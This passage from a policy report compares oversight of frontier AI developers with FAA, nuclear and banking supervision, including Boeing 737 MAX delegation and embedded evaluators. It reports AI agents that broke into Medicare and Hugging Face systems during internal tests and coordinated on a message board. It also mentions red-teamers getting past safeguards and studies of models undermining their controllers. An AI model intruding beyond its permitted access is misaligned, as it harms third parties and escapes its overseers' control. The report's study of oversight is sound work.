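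Under the Code's five-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, if the Code covers a model breaking into someone else's computer as well as a breach of the developer's own security. OpenAI could also have argued that the Act did not apply, because the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. Even with a report, the European Commission would have had to choose to warn the Australian government. Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU with which it has a confidentiality agreement.

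### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he admitted the company's response "was not good enough".

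OpenAI was reviewing billions of training and test runs, and it has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents of this kind. The size of that search helps explain why it took until August to find the Medicare break-in, but it explains less well why OpenAI then took 29 days to report it. Anthropic told two of its three affected organisations three days after finding the incidents. OpenAI itself told Hugging Face within a day, though by then Hugging Face had already gone public and OpenAI had less to gain by waiting.

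According to PYMNTS, the company's other explanation is that the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by AI models. This is true, but a company doesn't need one to tell a government that it broke into the government's website.

OpenAI has since offered its own disclosure standard. An email from an Australian ministerial office cites press reports that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Counting from 12 August, the longer limit would have expired on 28 August. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so it could delay publication for a long time and still meet the limit. The company told the Australian committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting, and it has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California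 to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### What better-staffed agencies could have changed

The Medicare break-in was publicly disclosed 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least 29 more to email Services Australia. Another 14 days passed between the email's arrival and public disclosure. AI specialists in government could have shortened those 14 days, but would have had little effect on the earlier delays.

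Staff with AI expertise would have helped most with understanding the notice. Someone who followed AI agents closely would have recognised from the email that this was more than a faulty website, especially two months after the Hugging Face break-in. But Australia already had an institute with that job. A rule requiring any notice from a frontier developer to be sent to the institute the same day would have required almost no extra resources and might have saved a week.

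Late disclosure by a developer is mostly a legal problem, since fixing it takes a deadline and a penalty, but specialists can still help by asking good questions. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. What they discussed and whether Altman knew about the portal are not public. A well-briefed minister might have asked whether OpenAI's review of past incidents had found anything in Australia. Altman could have avoided answering, but that would have been harder in person.

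A reporting deadline doesn't help when the developer has missed the incident itself. In such cases, ordinary cybersecurity staff at the organisation under attack may matter more than experts at a regulator. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but Services Australia did not, and Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing either. A regulator could also require developers to search their old records regularly, but it would need enough expertise to tell a serious search from a superficial one.

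### Employees who report their own company

Employees can tell a government what their company has left out. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers from retaliation if they report dangers or violations, and the state can pass on their reports just as it can the companies' own. The law also requires a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. In the EU, employees can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

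California's whistleblower protection mainly covers employees who work on AI risks and have reason to believe that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. If an OpenAI engineer had seen the agents' message board in May and thought the company was taking it too lightly, she would have struggled to show either. Like the threshold for company reports, this one is hardest to meet when a warning would be most useful.

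A potential whistleblower might not have realised what she was looking at. The staff who investigated the June alert let the test continue, and according to OpenAI's report, the significance of the message board was not clear in early July to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. Whistleblowers are better at exposing problems that a company knowingly conceals than problems it has noticed but misjudged.

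The official who receives such a report has to understand it, and can't ask the company to explain it without risking revealing the employee's identity. This is a good reason for a regulator to employ people who have worked at an AI developer, as long as those who handle the report have no ties to the company it concerns.

### What the inquiries have produced

In Australia, a rapid review made 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted all of them on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with several agencies, including Services Australia. Services Australia, which had been slow to read the email, therefore helped to review the government's handling of it. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the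 review criticised the nine-day delay.

The review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The government's own plans go further, with legislation in 2027 and a regulator that can impose penalties and evaluate models independently. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which should make them less inclined to wait for more facts before reporting. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by AI.

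OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences in Australia for the Medicare break-in. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

American inquiries had produced little by early September. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail", Mission Local reported, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation. Bonta can demand evidence METR agreed not to pursue, including records of who at OpenAI knew about the warnings in May and June, but his office will need staff who can interpret it.

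## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration: certification delegated to the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on industry more heavily than any of the AI bodies described so far. It lets Boeing employees decide, on the government's behalf, whether much of a new Boeing aircraft meets the safety rules. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the investigations documented in unusual detail how this arrangement worked.

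### Who the delegates are and what they decide

The fullest account of this case is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Federal law has long allowed the FAA to delegate certification work. Under the present system, in full operation since 2009, the FAA authorises a company, which then appoints delegates from its own employees. Boeing had about 1,500 delegates. They legally represent the FAA, but Boeing pays and supervises them, so they are closer to Boeing than private evaluators are to the AI companies whose models they test.

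A delegate examines designs and test results and decides whether a part of the aircraft meets a particular requirement. The FAA is supposed to review this work, focusing on the riskiest parts, and to have its own engineers, rather than delegates, assess new or safety-critical features. The FAA issues the type certificate that approves the whole design.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed each delegate, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the newer one, Boeing's managers and advisers filtered what reached the FAA's specialists, which spared them many enquiries. One former Boeing engineer, a delegate under both systems, told the Seattle Times that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and he thought that check had gone. The FAA can still remove a delegate but seldom does, and one case under the old system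 took more than three years.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks.

### How MCAS got through certification

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the position of the engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too steep. The plane had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS relied on only one, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

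Boeing found in its hazard assessments that an unintended MCAS activation could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds, but in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator. Boeing still assumed that pilots would cope. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classed MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. Four delegates knew about the simulator result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

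In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting's minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed to the plan. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the employees had only decided to keep the name MCAS, but according to the same minutes that name was for internal use.

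Boeing widened the system's authority in March 2016 so that it could move the stabiliser, the surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down, further at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Three FAA offices needed to know about the redesign:

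| FAA office | Its job | What it knew before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set pilot training requirements | Not told of the redesign, though it approved the change to the manual |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversee Boeing's delegates | Not told; Boeing had not updated its certification plans |
| Aircraft Certification Office | Take part in test flights | Knew, because the redesign affected its tests, but did not tell the other two |

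The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019) found that the FAA had originally kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, then passed them to Boeing's delegates. The FAA had commissioned this study of the certification, and the committee quotes it at length. Because MCAS was a new feature, the FAA was supposed to review it itself.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The following March a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crash killed another 157 people.

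### Forty-five staff and 1,500 delegates

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegates had 45 employees, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Of these, 24 were engineers, only six of them senior. There were more than 60 delegates for each engineer. The Transportation Department's Inspector General counted 42 staff, 23 of them engineers. The engineers also did certification work themselves, which left them less time for oversight.

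In a 2016 Boeing survey of its delegates, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Two senior managers of the MAX programme knew of the survey but told investigators they did not consider pressure a significant problem. The survey did not measure how often delegates gave in, but it took place at the height of work on the MAX. The FAA already had evidence of divided loyalties from enforcement investigations, which had found delegates representing Boeing's interests. A 2015 settlement included the FAA's requirement that the two most senior people in Boeing's delegate organisation "will not advocate" for the company.

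The FAA surveyed its own safety staff in late 2019 and early 2020. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Among all respondents, 43% did not think the FAA delegated appropriately, though 71% said their immediate manager supported safety. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. The survey also followed the 737 MAX crashes, which gave employees reason to look for faults.

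### Expertise, withheld information or compliant managers

There are three explanations for the FAA's failure, and the evidence for each comes from different events.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought 24 engineers might not be enough for the Federal Aviation Administration to oversee Boeing. It noted that each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff from the agency, some of them new to the work. It added that the agency's engineers may not have understood the MAX well enough to judge it, because they had been so little involved in it. If so, delegating certification to Boeing worsened the lack of expertise it was supposed to make up for.

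But people with the right expertise did notice problems with MCAS. In December 2015 a delegate asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a delegate questioned its repeated activation after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft. Both problems contributed to the crashes. Boeing colleagues explained the concerns away, and nobody passed them to the FAA because no rule required it.

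This supports the second explanation, that the FAA did not get information Boeing had, which is the best documented of the three for MCAS. It doesn't explain everything, because the FAA's own test pilots knew about the redesign and their office failed to tell colleagues. A better-staffed oversight office might also have asked about MCAS unprompted.

The third explanation is that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives two main examples, a dispute over the MAX's rudder cables and one over lightning protection on the 787, another Boeing airliner. In both, managers overruled specialists who thought the design was unsafe or broke the rules. More engineers would have made no difference in these disputes, because the FAA already had the right advice. Neither dispute concerned MCAS, however, and the FAA's specialists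 were in no position to give a warning about MCAS that managers could overrule.

The committee attributes the weak oversight to regulatory capture. The expansion of delegation fits Carpenter and Moss's test for capture better than any decision about MCAS. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on its certification process. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee co-chaired the resulting committee, and its recommendations led the agency to extend delegation. Unions representing FAA staff objected in February 2017 that expecting a profit-making company always to judge its own compliance correctly "contradicts human nature". Industry clearly had influence, but an agency short of engineers might have chosen much the same policy without it.

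### The case for delegation

The FAA could not have hired enough people to do all this work itself. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a travel blog post that defends delegation, puts the agency's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. Replacing 1,500 delegates with full-time officials would have nearly quintupled the FAA's engineering staff for one manufacturer. Many delegates presumably have other duties, so the FAA would have needed fewer than 1,500 replacements, but still far more engineers than it had. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason.

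The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. In the two decades before the Lion Air crash, deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95%, and from 2010 to 2018 US airlines had one passenger death. These figures make it unlikely that the system routinely approved dangerous aircraft.

The safety record is weaker evidence for the way Boeing's delegates worked. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control also make flying safer. For half of those two decades, the FAA had not fully introduced the present system, in which companies choose the delegates. The figures also cover US airlines, so the two MAX crashes would not appear in them.

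The shortage of engineers explains why the FAA delegated most tasks, but not why it delegated MCAS. The agency would have needed only a few of its own specialists, not 1,500, to review that one new system.

### What the evidence shows about cause

At most, delegation removed a chance to catch the error of making MCAS depend on one sensor before anyone flew with it. It did not cause that error or put a faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The committee, drawing on the Joint Authorities Technical Review, thinks FAA engineers who knew the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the aircraft's other controls. That is plausible, because delegates inside Boeing saw part of the danger, but nobody can test it.

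Close government attention to a known hazard did not guarantee a safe design for the Boeing 787. The FAA knew that the aircraft's lithium batteries could catch fire and set nine special conditions for them in 2007, but two batteries failed in January 2013 and the agency grounded the aircraft. US accident investigators found that Boeing had overlooked the worst effects of a battery fire in its safety assessment, and that the FAA had not caught the omission in its review.

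The House investigation also examined delegation only at Boeing. If other manufacturers' delegates worked under similar rules and reported problems promptly, Boeing's culture would be a better explanation than delegation itself. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the FAA let Boeing's delegates accept many of the plans for showing that the MAX complied, which did not appear to be common practice elsewhere.

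The investigators also disagree about whether anyone broke the rules. In a fact sheet on its reform bill, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) says that relying on a single sensor violated an FAA requirement. According to AVweb, the Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Both could be right, since people can follow a process correctly and still approve a forbidden design. If the processes were at fault, independent FAA engineers following the same guidance might have made some of the same mistakes.

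### Reforms, the door plug and Boeing's powers since 2025

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects as a delegate, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs. It also forbids company supervisors from interfering with delegates' work. These changes mainly address withheld information and pressure inside the company, and would do less to prevent an FAA manager from overruling his own engineers.

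Two months later the Inspector General judged the response incomplete, concluding that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The Inspector General also doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify future high-risk problems among Boeing's delegates. Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them.

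Meanwhile, the FAA had taken back Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates for two models. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Only FAA inspectors could issue them for new 737 MAX aircraft from November 2019, and for new 787s from February 2022, after repeated production defects. Boeing's delegates kept their other work. In August 2023 FAA officials tried to return the power, but the Inspector General found that the officials had used no objective criteria and, for the 787, had relied on only three inspections, according to View from the Wing.

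In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, which stopped the attempt. The cause was a production fault rather than an error in certifying the design. By then FAA inspectors had been issuing the final certificate for every new MAX for more than four years, but their approval at the end of production had not been enough to prevent the blowout.

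The FAA renewed Boeing's overall authority to use delegates for three years in May 2025. That September it began a trial in which Boeing's delegates and FAA inspectors issued airworthiness certificates for the two models in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced that after eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" from both, and it returned the power to Boeing in full on 20 July 2026. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said inspectors could now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production, which is a sensible use of their time after the door plug accident.

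The trial is much better evidence than three inspections. It compared company delegates with officials doing the same job, which hardly anyone has done in AI. But the announcement gives no figures, and Boeing's delegates knew the FAA was watching. The two groups also checked different aircraft, whereas the repeat checks in Gujarat covered the same plants. Even a perfect result would apply only to checking finished aircraft against an approved design. Boeing still cannot approve new models such as the MAX 7 and MAX 10 on its own, and the trial did not test whether a delegate who doubted a design would tell the FAA.

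### Why aviation is an imperfect guide to AI

An aircraft manufacturer cannot put a new design into service without the FAA's approval. A delegate who refuses to make a finding can therefore delay a very valuable product, which is why she is useful to the FAA and why she comes under pressure. Frontier AI developers usually don't need government approval to release a model, even in the EU. Under those laws, an AI company that employed government delegates could release a model over their objections.

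Aviation delegates also work from binding technical standards, so when one decides that a part complies, an FAA engineer can check the decision against a written requirement. Boeing's delegates still interpreted those requirements too narrowly, and the committee acknowledges that they broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent. Because most AI evaluations have no agreed pass mark, a delegate at an AI company would often have to choose the standard as well as apply it, which would give the company more room to influence the result.

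The FAA also had decades of experience with the 737, which it first certified in 1967. The MAX was the twelfth variant. Engineers had learned which failures to look for, and accident investigators could recover flight data and trace a crash to one sensor. Frontier AI developers often release a new model within months of the last, so a regulator might have little time to learn which delegates' judgement it could trust before they were signing off on a different system.

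## Whether a small regulator can oversee a much larger developer

The FAA office responsible for Boeing had 24 engineers to oversee about 1,500 delegates. Frontier AI developers also have many more specialists than the public bodies that deal with them, and pay far better.

| | Technical staff | Highest ordinary pay | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 (2026) | £145,000, about $195,000 (May 2026) | £66 million, about $88 million (2026) |
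| US CAISI | About 30, an estimate (fiscal 2026) | $195,200 (2025) | $10 million plus part of a loan (fiscal 2026) |
| EU AI Office | Most of the 40-plus people in its safety unit (mid-2026) | About $120,000 (2025) | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Unknown | Multimillion-dollar packages (May 2026) | Unknown |

The figure for CAISI is a rough estimate. Its fiscal 2026 funding would pay for about 33 people, and the Institute for Progress assumes six to ten technical staff for each support employee, similar to the ratios at AISI and METR.

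The three developers each employ thousands of people but don't routinely publish how many are technical. Comparing a company's total headcount with a public body's specialists would exaggerate the gap. The film *The AI Doc* puts the number of people working on artificial general intelligence at more than 20,000 and the number focused on AI safety at under 200, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The safety figure is hard to believe, since AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff.

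Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's whole annual budget.

### AI systems that do part of the research

Even an exact count of staff would understate the gap if a developer's AI systems do some of its engineers' work. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers interviewed Anthropic's staff and saw test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

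METR's estimate is uncertain, and the blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. But according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR concluded that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

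A regulator can also use AI, but the developer has its newest model first and far more computing power to run it. If AI helps a developer's staff produce twice as much research, a regulator that hasn't grown has twice as much to check.

Outsiders also have to take much of METR's estimate on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't apply to sharing it with a regulator that can protect secrets.

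### Four premises of the pessimistic argument

The difference in resources suggests a simple argument that small regulators cannot do the job:

1. A regulator oversees a developer by checking its work.
2. Checking the work takes expertise comparable to the developer's.
3. Comparable expertise takes comparable numbers of people.
4. No government can hire that many.

If all of this is true, a small regulator will fail however able its staff are.

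Oversight includes examining how a developer manages risk as well as checking its technical work. US bank examiners mostly assess whether a bank has a sound process for finding and managing its own risks. They go through the underlying data only when the subject is important or they suspect the bank has misled them. An AI regulator could likewise ask who at a developer has the power to stop a dangerous test and what happens after an alert. Those questions would have been useful at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff advised that a hacking test could continue. An official can ask them without knowing how to train a model. But a company with a good process can still approve a bad model, so the regulator has to do some technical checking too.

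A regulator does need the kind of expertise developers have, because its staff must know how a test can mislead. But developers also lack some of the knowledge a regulator would want, and hiring more people from the companies would not supply it. Companies and outside evaluators both told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to design tests whose results apply beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from one model to systems of several agents.

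Governments could afford many more specialists than they have. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its testing centre if it spent the same share of its government budget as the UK does. At the Institute's estimate of the cost per person, that would pay for nearly 1,900 staff. The money need not come from taxpayers, because developers could pay fees for their own supervision, as banks commonly do. Finding 1,900 suitable people would be harder. Many would have to come from the developers, so a government that matched the companies' staff numbers would have far more conflicts of interest to manage.

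The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that checking takes as many people as building.

### Whether checking takes as much work as building

A single failure is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard is strong, so a few good people can test the safeguards of a much larger company. AISI's red team, for example, needed about six hours to get past safeguards that OpenAI had presumably spent far longer building.

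A small regulator can also check a large company's records by sampling them. If a developer submits the results of 200 safety tests and has misreported ten of them, a regulator that reruns 30 tests at random has an 81% chance of including at least one false result. If a developer ten times the size submits 2,000 results, 100 of them false, rerunning 30 still gives a 79% chance. The number of tests the regulator needs to rerun depends mainly on how common false results are, and hardly at all on the size of the company.

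Sampling is seriously limited because it can expose a false result but not a test that nobody thought to run. Showing that a model is safe requires searching for dangers in general, and no fixed amount of work completes that search. The developer has the same difficulty but has more people to keep looking.

Incidents can also produce more evidence than a small team can read, as METR and Redwood found with the Hugging Face break-in. The Institute for Progress is more hopeful about routine testing. It expects a public body to need most of its engineers at the start, because a test, once built, can be used for many years before a major update. That seems optimistic, since models improve every few months and a test can quickly become too easy. The Institute itself points out that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly,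 or failed only because the question was faulty.

Showing that a developer's safety claim is wrong often takes much less work than showing that the model is safe. A small regulator has a much better chance of overseeing a larger developer if the law lets it reject claims that the developer has failed to support. If the regulator must first prove that the model is dangerous, it has to do the harder work itself.

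### Safety cases: making the developer prove its claim

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. An operator must explain what could go wrong on its platform and how it controls each danger, and it cannot operate until the regulator accepts the case.

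For an AI model, the main claim might be that it cannot give a novice significant help with a biological weapon. The developer could support this with two smaller claims, that skilled testers failed to get past the safeguards and that nobody can steal a copy of the model that lacks those safeguards. The regulator can look for the weakest step, perhaps that the testers had only two days, and ask for better evidence there without repeating all the work.

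METR could find fault with Anthropic's February risk report by reading it critically, but it needed evidence from outside the report to accept its conclusion. Under a safety-case law, Anthropic would have had to supply that evidence.

Safety cases shift the burden of proof to the developer only if an inadequate case has consequences. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI has described its outside assessments as complementing its own safety cases. However, no public body has to accept those cases before OpenAI proceeds. Even in the EU, the regulator has to find much of the evidence of danger itself before it can order a company to reduce a systemic risk.

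Safety cases have also failed badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A recent safety case for the aircraft, which BAE Systems had helped to write, missed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that they used the safety case to document what they already believed.

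An AI developer could make the same mistake. It would also choose which evidence officials see, which makes information capture possible. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring companies to list failed and abandoned tests, and by selecting some tests itself.

A small regulator would also have to decide how much doubt about a model's safety to accept. Current evaluation methods can't prove that a frontier model is safe, so requiring proof would block every release. The regulator would still need to require more than a well-written argument, or it would block none. Technical staff can explain how much uncertainty remains, but elected politicians should decide how much of it the public has to bear.

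### Nuclear inspectors who live near the plant

A regulator can also make a small staff more effective by having the same people follow one company continuously. They learn how the company works and whom to ask, and don't have to start again with each new product. This suits AI because some dangers arise before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, so tests shortly before a launch would not have caught them.

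The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power site. They watch the control room, follow maintenance work and can go almost anywhere without notice. Specialists from elsewhere in the agency carry out the more technical inspections. The agency limits inspectors to seven years at one site so that they don't come to see the plant as its managers do, but this means it regularly moves away the person who knows the plant best.

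Resident inspectors haven't always prevented serious trouble. In late 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection. The agency had inspectors at the plant and the legal power to close it, but senior officials let it run until the following February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The Commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to limit the owner's costs.

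### Bank examiners and the New York Fed

Banking is closer to AI in that most of the evidence is in documents and computer systems rather than machinery. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Covering three frontier developers the same way would take 45 to 60 people, which is about half of AISI's technical staff but well beyond what CAISI can afford. The numbers are manageable mainly because so few companies train frontier models.

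The New York Fed's experience is less encouraging about how such teams behave. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what had gone wrong. Beim (2009) interviewed staff and described excessive deference to the banks and a fear of contradicting superiors. One person told him they had noticed capture within three weeks of starting the job. People interviewed after a disaster can exaggerate because they are looking for someone to blame, but these staff were criticising their own institution.

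Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. *Inside the New York Fed* (Bernstein 2014, ProPublica) describes a recording in which her superior called one Goldman deal "legal but shady". In another, a colleague worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future. The Fed dismissed Segarra after seven months. She said this was because she refused to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed denied it, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

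The recordings come from one examiner with a grievance and do not show how typical those meetings were. But they fit what Beim had heard two years before the examiner arrived. They also show an official who had a legal right to a bank's information worrying about losing the bank's cooperation, much as an evaluator without that right might.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) lists safeguards that include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised. It also suggests examining the same subject at several companies at once. An AI regulator could, for instance, compare how each developer monitors its own agents, a comparison METR avoided in its study of four companies. An examiner who has grown used to one company's methods would then see how others do the same work.

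### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that in early October both companies were still seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

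On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with company computers and office space. They can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

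Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. The consulting company Accenture is also an evaluator, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and Tom's Guide notes that the two already run a joint business group. An open letter on conditions for evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, opposes significant commercial ties like the joint group.

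OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the people or systems that control them. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of models' behaviour. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this study would be less extensive than the assessment METR had proposed.

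Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is harder to describe as an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, ITPro reported, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

| | Employer | What they can see | Time at one company | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear resident inspector | The regulator | Almost anything at the plant | Up to seven years | The regulator publishes most inspection reports |
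| New York Fed examiner | The New York Fed | Bank records, by legal right | Varies, with rotation | Findings mostly confidential |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Roughly what internal risk teams see | No announced limit | METR publishes, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo | Selected models, records and staff | Four months | Apollo publishes two reports, with redactions |

Apollo can talk freely only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would make it difficult for a worried engineer to tell Apollo about something her managers had missed. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo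 establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also lets assessors ask to speak to more employees. These limits on access support the critics for now, because an employee who needed permission to talk to most of her colleagues would struggle to do her job.

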